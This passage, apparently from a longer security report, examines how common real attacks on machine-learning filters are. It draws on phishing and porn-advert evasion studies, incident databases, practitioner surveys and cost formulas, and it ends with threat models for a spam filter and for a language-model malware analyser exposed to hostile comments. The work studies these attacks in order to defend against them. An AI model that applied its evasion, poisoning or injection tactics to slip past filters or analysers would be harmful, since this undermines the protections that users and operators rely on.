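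In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers restricted their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often, which left 9,174 pages with uncertain results. Two researchers independently checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and met regularly to settle disagreements. They stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had found 100 candidates. The other 4,500 pages they checked had produced uncertain results because they differed from anything in the detector's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

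| What the phisher had done | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Altered the company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the picture | 20 |
| Left out the company name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

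The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined tricks. Most of the common ones stop software from reading the text in a logo, as spammers did in 2006 by scattering dots behind their letters.

These tricks require no calculation, unlike the adversarial examples in most research papers. To compute one of those, an attacker uses the model's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. An algorithm then searches for small changes that together reverse the model's verdict, ideally without a person noticing. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that phishers were unlikely to have used gradients, since simple tricks worked well enough. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove this, because a blurred logo looks the same whether the phisher used an algorithm or guessed.

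The conclusion is weaker still because the sample contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A well-computed adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would have passed without reaching the analysts. The sample is therefore better evidence about mediocre attempts at evasion than about the most skilled ones.

Some of the 100 pages may not be deliberate evasion. A phisher who copies a small logo and enlarges it gets a blurred one, and a phisher in a hurry may leave out the logo. If the unexamined pages were similar to the examined ones, about 200 of the 9,174 contained such possible tricks, which is at most about 0.1% of the pages the detector analysed that month. This figure covers only pages that left the detector undecided, so it doesn't measure how many phishers fooled it completely.

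### Altered pictures on Chinese social networks

In a larger study, *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched 4,042,698 pictures collected between March and August 2018 from the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the microblogging service Sina Weibo. They were looking for sexual pictures that advertised something, usually pornography or sex apps, and that someone had distorted to get past automatic checks.

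An advertiser's picture has to include contact details, so their search program kept only pictures with text or a scannable code. The picture also has to remain attractive, so some part of the body must stay recognisable. The program therefore located the people in each picture and examined each of them separately, so that distortion elsewhere in the picture interfered less. Finally, it ran the remaining pictures through four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and counted only those that at least one missed.

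It found 4,353 pictures, or about 1 in 930. The share was 0.42% on Weibo and 0.09% on Tieba. Neither figure is a rate for the whole platform, and the researchers had collected the Weibo pictures from comments under popular accounts, where they expected spammers to post. A single campaign supplied 1,325 of the pictures (30%), so one busy group could change the result considerably. Counting postings instead of pictures would also change the result, because 251 users had posted one of these pictures 4,171 times.

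The accuracy of the count is hard to judge from the program's test results. On 500 pictures that people had labelled, the program found 212 of the 250 distorted advertisements and wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 other pictures. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than 300,000 of the four million pictures. The researchers describe their finds as confirmed, so the total depends more on that confirmation than on the test.

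The advertisers' methods were as simple as the phishers'. They had added visual noise to 49% of the pictures, covered part of 35%, rotated 25% and blurred 19%. Changed colours, added textures and transparency each appeared in fewer than 4%. The distortion was usually obvious, but that didn't matter to the advertisers as long as viewers still understood the ad. They therefore had little use for an algorithm that hides changes to a picture.

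These tricks worked against the four detectors the researchers tried. Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the pictures, and 35.6% of the pictures got past all four. These figures understate the detectors' performance because the researchers had excluded every picture that all four caught. It is also unclear which filters the platforms were using. Baidu, which runs Tieba, offered one of the four detectors, but Tieba may not have run every picture through it.

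Yuan and colleagues also searched directly for computed adversarial examples, meaning clean-looking pictures that evaded all four detectors, and found none. To test their search program, they computed 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model, which judged all of them harmless. The program caught 196. This is better evidence of absence than the phishing study offers, because the researchers measured how often their method detects such examples.

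The search may still have been too strict, because it required a picture to evade all four detectors. An adversarial example computed against one model often fails against another, and an advertiser needs to deceive only the filter on the platform he is using, so the researchers could have overlooked a picture computed for a single target. The 200 test pictures were also aimed at Yahoo's model, not at the search program, so the 196 detections don't show how well the program would detect pictures made by an attacker who knew about it.

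Both studies predate the malware that addresses language models, and the 84 samples that Cisco Talos collected can't show how common such malware is.

### What incident collections count

Before asking for the phishing pages, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports submitted by journalists, researchers and others. In August 2022, it held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

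The search probably missed attacks, because most reports come from people who don't use researchers' vocabulary. A newspaper is more likely to write that somebody "tricked" a face check than that they evaded a classifier. A matching report may also describe only a laboratory demonstration. The eight results are consistent with the view that few people had reported such attacks, but reading the entries would give a more reliable count than searching them for jargon.

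The collection had grown to 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites 1,366 incidents, from 5,499 reports, for March 2026. That is about four reports per incident, so counting reports mostly measures press attention.

Both totals count incidents, which need not involve an attack. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that the editors define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. A biased hiring program qualifies, and so does a swindler's use of AI to deceive someone, although neither is an attack on a machine learning system.

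The same paper argues that people report so few AI harms that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This is plausible for accidents and discrimination, where a victim can complain, but not for attacks on filters. Most of the recorded incidents may not be attacks, so their number can't be treated as a lower bound for attacks. A mail user who receives one more spam message also has no reason to report it to a database.

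Larger collections can be less informative. The security organisation OWASP publishes a ranking of the main risks in applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares this ranking with a collection of 7,714 "incidents". Of the 6,639 that had a usable label, 6,297 came from public registers of software flaws. An entry in these registers, such as the Proofpoint one, records that an attack was possible. Often a researcher had found the flaw and the vendor had repaired it. The other 342 came from a database of AI controversies, which contains news summaries on subjects such as discrimination and deepfakes.

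MITRE's ATLAS is closer to the subject because it collects attacks on AI systems. It opened in June 2021 with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021) and had 33 by October 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). The highest count, 57, comes from an undated page by the training company EC-Council. Some of the cases in ATLAS are tests by researchers, such as the one against Cylance's malware detector, so the page's description of all 57 as "real-world" is too generous.

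The growth of ATLAS doesn't measure growth in attacks, because the number of recorded cases also depends on how many people look for them and how easy they are to report. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft and several banks, contributed more than 20 new case studies. The project also made it easier to submit material, and ATLAS moved to monthly releases.

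In 2025, MITRE ATLAS began to grade the evidence for each attack technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. Readers can use the grades to set aside techniques known only from the laboratory. But one incident is enough for the highest grade, so a technique that a single group tried once gets the same grade as one that spammers use every day.

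### Eight supposedly real attacks

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, checked whether supposedly "real-world" attacks had happened outside academic research, against the wishes of the organisation concerned, and with intent to do harm. They took their candidates mainly from ATLAS and added some well-known research papers that claimed to be practical.

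For each case, they asked whether the attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal, whether the attack would have achieved that goal, and whether ordinary defences outside machine learning would have largely prevented the attack. They also noted whether the attack had happened only on prepared research data, whether academics had carried it out without malice against a realistic system, and whether someone had only reported a weakness to the company.

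| Case | Main objection | Defence they considered |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance's malware detector | Researchers reported the weakness to the vendor | A more robust model |
| Copying a translation service | Academic test of one language pair; a full copy would take over 5,000 runs | None needed |
| Exposed face-recognition data and code | An outsider reported the exposure | Offline storage, marked data, yes-or-no answers |
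| Patterned hat against face recognition | Academic test; the hat attracts attention | Cropping, a varying threshold, a human check |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Researchers reported it; other parts of the filter still worked | None needed |
| Shanghai tax platform | Ordinary defences would have largely prevented it | Registration in person, a cryptographic key |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google results | None, but no machine learning was needed | None needed |
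| Sound that deceives a voice check | Academic test in a known room | Accepting only registered devices |

Only the Shanghai case was a crime against a machine-learning check. Raff and colleagues, like AVID, count the face value of the invoices as money fraudulently obtained. The dispute between Google and Microsoft was commercial, and Microsoft denied copying in the way Google described. The other six cases were tests or reported weaknesses.

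The selection of cases affects the one-in-eight figure, so it isn't an estimate of how many published attacks are real. Adding research papers raised the share of academic tests. Raff and colleagues also removed cases in which people had worked by hand, without an algorithm, such as Tay, although the phishers and advertisers in the field samples appear to work that way. The sorting is therefore good evidence that documented crimes using computed attacks were scarce in 2023, but weak evidence about attacks on machine learning systems in general.

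Their judgements about ordinary defences are also uneven. They recommend fingerprints as a harder check for the tax platform, but many fingerprint readers also use machine learning, and a fraudster could attack them too. Registration in person is more convincing, though it would remove the convenience that led the platform to use face checks.

### Asking practitioners

Surveys could in principle uncover attacks that companies never publish, but the early ones mostly didn't ask about them. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked 28 companies in 11 industries for their views on attacks against machine learning. According to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants didn't know how to respond to such an attack, and poisoning worried them most. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to making their models robust.

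Two years later, Grosse and colleagues asked a larger group of practitioners what they thought of countermeasures. Apruzzese and colleagues summarize the prevailing answer as "Why do so?" In the same year, Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers and found that most did not understand enough to secure their systems, although a third felt insecure about such attacks.

These answers show that defending machine learning systems was a low priority. They are poor evidence that attacks were rare, since people who don't know what an attack looks like will not report one. Developers may also be the wrong people to ask. Someone who trains a fraud model sees its error rate, but the investigator who handles the losses may work in another department and not know a model was involved.

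Informed practitioners could reach the same conclusion for a better reason. In a 2022 public discussion, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his company should prioritize adversarial examples when many other, more common attacks already got past detection. His view rests on experience with malware, but he works for a vendor and gave no figures in that remark.

The wording of a survey question can change the result as much as the choice of respondents. A company asked "Has anyone attacked your AI system?" could answer yes because of a stolen password, a user who talked a chatbot into swearing, or a test by its own staff. To be useful here, a survey would have to ask whether somebody had deliberately changed an input or training data, which model the change affected, and how the company found out.

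Even when a survey asks a good question, the companies that answer may differ from those that don't. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies know that somebody has attacked one of their models. If half of these companies answer the survey but only a tenth of the others do, 10 of the 108 replies report an attack. That is 9%, although only 2% of all the companies know of one. The survey's figure could instead be too low if attacked companies prefer to keep quiet. And if another 80 companies had been attacked without noticing, the true share would be 10%, and the survey's 9% would be close to it only by coincidence.

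Forecasts have been no more reliable. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the consultancy Gartner predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples by 2022. The field samples and incident collections do not support a share near 30%, although none of them measured these attacks as a share of all cyberattacks.

### Rare, or rarely noticed

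Both the field studies and Raff's sorting show that attackers use simple methods when those work. Their findings differ from some of the literature on how common attacks on machine learning systems are, partly because people count different things. Yuan and colleagues found thousands of altered pictures on two websites in a few months, so evasion by hand is not unusual. Computed adversarial examples are much rarer, and neither field study found a clear one.

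*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), describes a large academic literature but relatively few documented attacks in operation. It calls the prevalence of such attacks low. That may be correct, but there would also be few documented cases if companies seldom recognised attacks or kept them private.

The case that attacks are truly rare is strongest for computed attacks. Attackers have easier methods, and Yuan's program caught nearly all the computed examples in its test but found none in the sample. The case is much weaker for poisoning, because outsiders can't compare a poisoned model with a clean copy. Gmail's filter was also the target of four known poisoning attempts in a few months, which suggests that attackers do try it.

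An operator could narrow the range without recognising a single attack. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's verdicts by hand. Every successful evasion is a false negative, so the share of false negatives sets an upper limit on the share of successful evasions. Suppose a mail service has people examine 3,000 randomly chosen messages that its filter delivered, and they find no spam. If 0.1% of delivered messages were spam, the chance of finding none would be

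0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The service could then be fairly confident that successful evasions make up less than 0.1% of delivered mail. If it delivers ten million messages a day, there could still be almost 10,000 evasions daily. The method requires someone to read users' mail, or users to volunteer it, as Hotmail users did for Lowd and Meek. It works better for web pages and public posts, which an operator can examine without intruding on anyone.

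## Which attackers should a learned security tool be built to withstand?

No filter can withstand every attacker. Preparing for one with complete knowledge of the model takes computing and staff time and usually reduces accuracy, but an operator who prepares only for clumsy spammers may fail to stop the first competent one. Researchers who follow classical computer security would design for a well-informed attacker. Others, many of whom work at companies that build or run such tools, would design for the attackers they see and spend money on stopping attacks that take few resources and do damage.

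### Assuming that the attacker knows

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Modern cryptographers therefore publish their methods and keep only a key secret. The group that poisoned SpamBayes and the Abilene traffic detector applies the same principle to learning systems, assuming that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and has some information about the training data. Their rule of "conservative design" says that a designer shouldn't assume limits on an attacker without a good reason. The argument is that secrets leak and attackers adapt, so a defence has to work against somebody who knows about it.

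Outsiders can learn how a security tool works. Anyone could download SpamAssassin, Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into the emails it checked, and Skylight could study Cylance's detector because the product ran on customers' own computers. If a cipher's design becomes public, the key still protects the messages, and if the key leaks, its owner can choose another. A learned model has no separate key, because its fitted numbers are both the design and the secret.

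In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) report findings from a team with full access to systems serving millions of users. They point out that publishing a neural network's parameters makes attacks strictly stronger, because an attacker can then calculate which changes to an input will alter the output, instead of having to estimate this from many queries. So while Kerckhoffs' principle is a good reason to expect a leak, it does little to justify publishing a model.

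A reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues suggested that a defence can reasonably be designed for attackers who can only send queries, but should not depend on attackers being unaware of it. A cap on the number of reports per account still works when spammers know about it, because they have to get more accounts to send more reports, whereas a secret list of suspicious words stops working once somebody publishes it.

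There is strong evidence that attackers adapt, including the spammers' contest with SpamAssassin's text reader. Evtimov and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly broken defences that scored highly on benchmarks once they knew how those defences worked. But attackers don't always adapt by becoming more sophisticated. When filters got better at catching spam pictures, some spammers probably just switched to links.

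A 2020 malware competition, also described by Apruzzese and colleagues, shows how hard it is to prepare for an adaptive attacker. Contestants built malware detectors in the first round, and the winning detector combined signatures, a learned model and a layer meant to counter attackers who probe a detector with repeated queries. It stopped 77% of the altered malware submitted in the second round. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, simply by hiding each malicious program inside another program. The detector's designers had expected attackers to adapt but did not know which method they would use.

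The SpamBayes group also warns against taking conservative design too far. It writes that studying an all-powerful attacker reveals little about how a learner performs against realistic ones and can make the learner's security look needlessly bleak. An attacker who can rewrite all the training data will defeat every filter, so assuming one doesn't help anyone choose between two filters. The group instead measures the damage at different levels of attacker information and effort.

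### Following the cost

The cost-based argument starts from the observation that real attackers guess, reuse old tricks and target whatever part of a system is cheapest to attack. Apruzzese and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The designer estimates how likely an attack is by comparing what it would earn the attacker with what it would cost. Likelihood and potential damage together give the risk, and a countermeasure is worthwhile if it costs little compared with that risk. Of the 88 research papers they examined, 27% didn't mention economics.

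Evtimov and colleagues make a similar argument using the work factor, which is the effort an attacker needs to defeat a defence. The idea comes from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. A good defence requires far more effort from the attacker than from the defender. In Evtimov and colleagues' tests, attackers rarely succeeded at the first attempt, even with thorough knowledge of the software and the model. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs could therefore make an attack much harder. They also traced many weaknesses to ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate wouldn't have removed them.

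The recorded cases mostly fit this description. Phishers blurred logos, malware writers copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word, and forged identity cards succeeded much more often than face swaps. In a medical example from Raff and colleagues, anyone who could alter a hospital scan unnoticed to make a model misdiagnose cancer could more easily change the written record.

Records contain only the attacks somebody noticed, and how much this matters depends on how each case was discovered. The sample of phishing pages left out any that fooled the detector completely. The Shanghai investigation, however, started from false tax invoices, so it could have uncovered the fraud no matter how well the video deceived the face check, yet the method it uncovered was simple. Cases discovered through a loss are therefore better evidence about skilled attackers than cases discovered through an alert,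 but there are too few of them to rule out expensive attacks that nobody has traced.

The claim that attackers choose the easiest part of a system to attack also describes only current conditions. Raff and colleagues warn that if a company improves only its ordinary security, the model will eventually become the easiest target. Waiting until then is risky because models can be slow to replace. Evtimov and colleagues found systems that had to keep old models running beside new ones because other software depended on the old models' stored outputs, so known weaknesses could remain for a long time.

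The two positions overlap. Evtimov and colleagues think crude attacks are more likely and just as hard to stop, but they still advise designers to assume that attackers know the defences and adapt to them. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, as long as companies are free to prioritise more common threats.

People disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. In the 2022 discussion about Sophos's priorities, Berlin argued that computing an adversarial example takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if somebody used them at scale. Battista Biggio, whose group had tested SpamAssassin's text reader, replied that researchers had only wanted to show that some designs were much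 less secure than others, and had never tried to get past a whole product. Apruzzese and colleagues thought both had a point, since Berlin was talking about mass attacks and researchers usually study subtle ones.

### When an attack pays

For an attacker who wants money, the comparison can be written as a formula. An attack pays when

messages sent × rise in pass rate × value per delivery > cost of the attack

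Suppose a spammer sends a million messages per campaign, and a trick raises the share that reach an inbox from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 4,000 more deliveries. If each delivery is worth $0.02 on average, the trick earns $80 per campaign. A trick that costs $10 recovers its cost in the first campaign, but one that costs $5,000 takes 63 campaigns to do so. If the operator retrains the filter after ten campaigns and the $5,000 trick stops working, the spammer has earned only $800 from it, for a net loss of $4,200.

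The formula assumes that the trick doesn't make the message less persuasive. If the altered message is worth only $0.01 per delivery, its 5,000 deliveries bring in $50. The original message would have brought in $20 from 1,000 deliveries, so the trick adds $30. The attacker then needs 167 campaigns to recover the $5,000 effort.

The result changes if a programmer sells the $5,000 tool to 100 spammers for $50 each. He recovers his costs, and under the original assumptions every buyer is $30 ahead after one campaign. Criminals have paid for a similar shared service, Scan4you. But a shared trick may stop working sooner, because every buyer's messages give the filter more examples to learn from.

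AI assistance lowers the cost of developing an attack. If it cut the cost from $5,000 to $500, a single spammer would need only seven campaigns to break even and would make a profit before the retraining. The actual saving is unknown. An attacker loses part of it if his AI agents produce false test results, as those in the laboratory that Sophos discovered probably did.

An attack doesn't need a million messages to pay. Suppose a fraudster sends 200 false invoices to finance departments, and one in 100 that arrive leads to a payment of $50,000. Each delivery is then worth $500. If a better disguise raises the pass rate from 10% to 60%, it earns

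200 × 0.5 × $500 = $50,000

The $5,000 effort earns back ten times its cost in one campaign. A filter that makes ordinary spam unprofitable may therefore be too weak to protect a company's finance department.

### When a more robust model pays

The defender has a similar calculation to make. A robust model is one that an attacker can't easily mislead with altered inputs. Such models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they ignore weak clues that are often useful but easy to fake. Raff and colleagues calculate how much accuracy an operator can afford to give up. If all errors cost the same and training costs are ignored, the two models break even when

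loss of accuracy = accuracy of the ordinary model × share of inputs that are attacks

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate on legitimate inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate overall to make no more errors than it. In 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model makes 495 errors on the 9,900 legitimate ones and gets all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595. A robust model with an error rate of 5.95% also makes 595 errors.

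Two of the assumptions favour the robust model: every attack defeats the ordinary model, and the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. Raff and colleagues also put the computation needed to train a robust model at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount. But assuming that a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary error favours the ordinary model. If an attack does ten times as much harm, the robust model breaks even at an accuracy of only about 86.3%.

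The answer therefore depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do, and operators seldom know either. Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build robust models yet, but their assumptions are disputable. The researchers treat the probability of poisoning as close to zero when the attacker has little or partial knowledge, and suggest digitally signing each labelled example so that nobody can alter it later. Records from Gmail and Hotmail contradict that estimate for filters that learn from their users. Spammers there submitted false labels through the ordinary report button, and a signature would only have confirmed that the labels arrived unaltered.

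### Attackers who don't need a profit

A state attacker may not follow the formula. A single message that gives it access to a ministry could justify months of work, even if 63 campaigns would never recover the cost. Raff and colleagues therefore advise governments and their suppliers to take robust models seriously now. They give the same advice to banks, because a successful attack on one can be so profitable, and to companies whose models are used in other firms' products, because an attacker who corrupts such a model can reach all of the supplier's customers.

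A state attacker may still choose a cheap method. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that even states have limited resources. UAC-0099, the Russia-aligned group that put a weapons request into its malware, used a trick that cost almost nothing. An operator who expects state attackers has to prepare for expensive attacks as well as cheap ones.

The formula also doesn't apply to people who act for fun or out of political conviction, such as the users who abused Tay, though making attacks harder may discourage some of them.

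### The attackers in official guidance

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy for NIST (2025) sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits*, the attackers range from "white-box" ones, who know the whole system, to "black-box" ones, who have limited access. A designer can use the taxonomy to check for overlooked types of attacker, but it doesn't settle which of them a particular spam filter should withstand. MITRE ATLAS's grades can help with that choice because they show which techniques a hostile actor has used at least once.

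The taxonomy also separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as chatbots. CADE reports that the taxonomy lists evasion under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. A language-model analyser uses a generative model to classify files, so it belongs to both groups and its operator should consult both lists.

Researchers use terms such as "white-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found papers in which a white-box attacker knows the training data and others in which the attacker does not. One paper's "gray-box" attacker had about the same knowledge as another's white-box attacker. The "box" also usually refers only to the model, while a real attacker faces the whole system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or no knowledge of each component.

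### A threat model in five parts

Threat models for machine learning usually describe an attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. For a tool in daily use, dividing capabilities into access, budget and feedback helps because the operator can influence each separately. For example, capping reports raises the budget an attacker needs, and hiding scores reduces the feedback an attacker gets. The strategy is better left unspecified, since attackers will change it.

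| Part | Spam filter that retrains on user reports | Language-model analyser for software packages |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver spam in bulk | Publish malware with a clean verdict, or with no verdict |
| Knowledge | The learning method, the role of reports and any caps, but not other people's mail | The model in use, the operator's request and texts that have worked elsewhere |
| Access | Can send mail and report messages from his own accounts | Writes everything in the package, but can't change the request or the other checks |
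| Budget | $5,000, enough for 10,000 accounts at $0.50 each | Hundreds of packages, and almost nothing for the hostile text |
| Feedback | Whether test messages reach his own inboxes | Whether a package stays online, plus full answers from the same model in private tests |

The amounts are illustrative, and an operator would replace them with its own estimates. Both columns assume a well-informed attacker with a limited budget. Knowledge is easy to copy once one person has it, so it is safer to assume that every attacker will get it. Each attacker still has to pay for their own accounts and messages.

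Engineers can turn the first column into a test. Suppose honest users send a million reports between two rounds of training, and the service counts at most five per account. The spammer's 10,000 accounts can then add 50,000 false reports, or 4.8% of the total. If he can send 100 million messages before the next training, each worth $0.02 if it arrives, he recovers his $5,000 once the pass rate rises by 0.25 percentage points:

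100,000,000 × 0.0025 × $0.02 = $5,000

The engineers can train the filter with and without 50,000 false reports and compare how much spam each version lets through. They should measure this on the kind of spam the false reports concern, because an average over all spam could hide the change. If the rise is less than 0.25 points, the attack is unprofitable for this spammer, but one who sends ten times as many messages could still profit.

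The same filter needs a second threat model for the focused attack, in which a bidder keeps a competitor's bid for a contract out of the inbox. If the contract is worth $20,000 to him, he can justify more effort than the spammer, and a test that measures how much spam gets through on average would not detect his attack.

The analyser differs from the spam filter most in the feedback an attacker receives. Gmail's filter runs only at Google, so a spammer has to test his messages there. An analyser may use a language model that anyone can rent or download, so a malware writer can test his text privately, as often as he likes, and read the complete answers. Hiding the verdict therefore protects the analyser less than it protects the spam filter.

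The attack also costs much less. Suppose a malware writer publishes 500 packages, and hostile comments raise the model's miss rate by 23 percentage points, as they did for the most vulnerable model in Cloudflare's test. Then 115 more packages get past the model, and the attack pays even if each of them is worth only a few cents. The operator should assume that any file may contain hostile text that its author has tested on the same model. For this tool, the cost-based and worst-case positions lead to the same design.

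The analyser's test should compare the whole tool's final decisions on the same files with and without hostile text. An operator that protects an energy company, the kind of target that UAC-0099 attacks, should also plan for an attacker who has months to prepare and needs to get only one file through.
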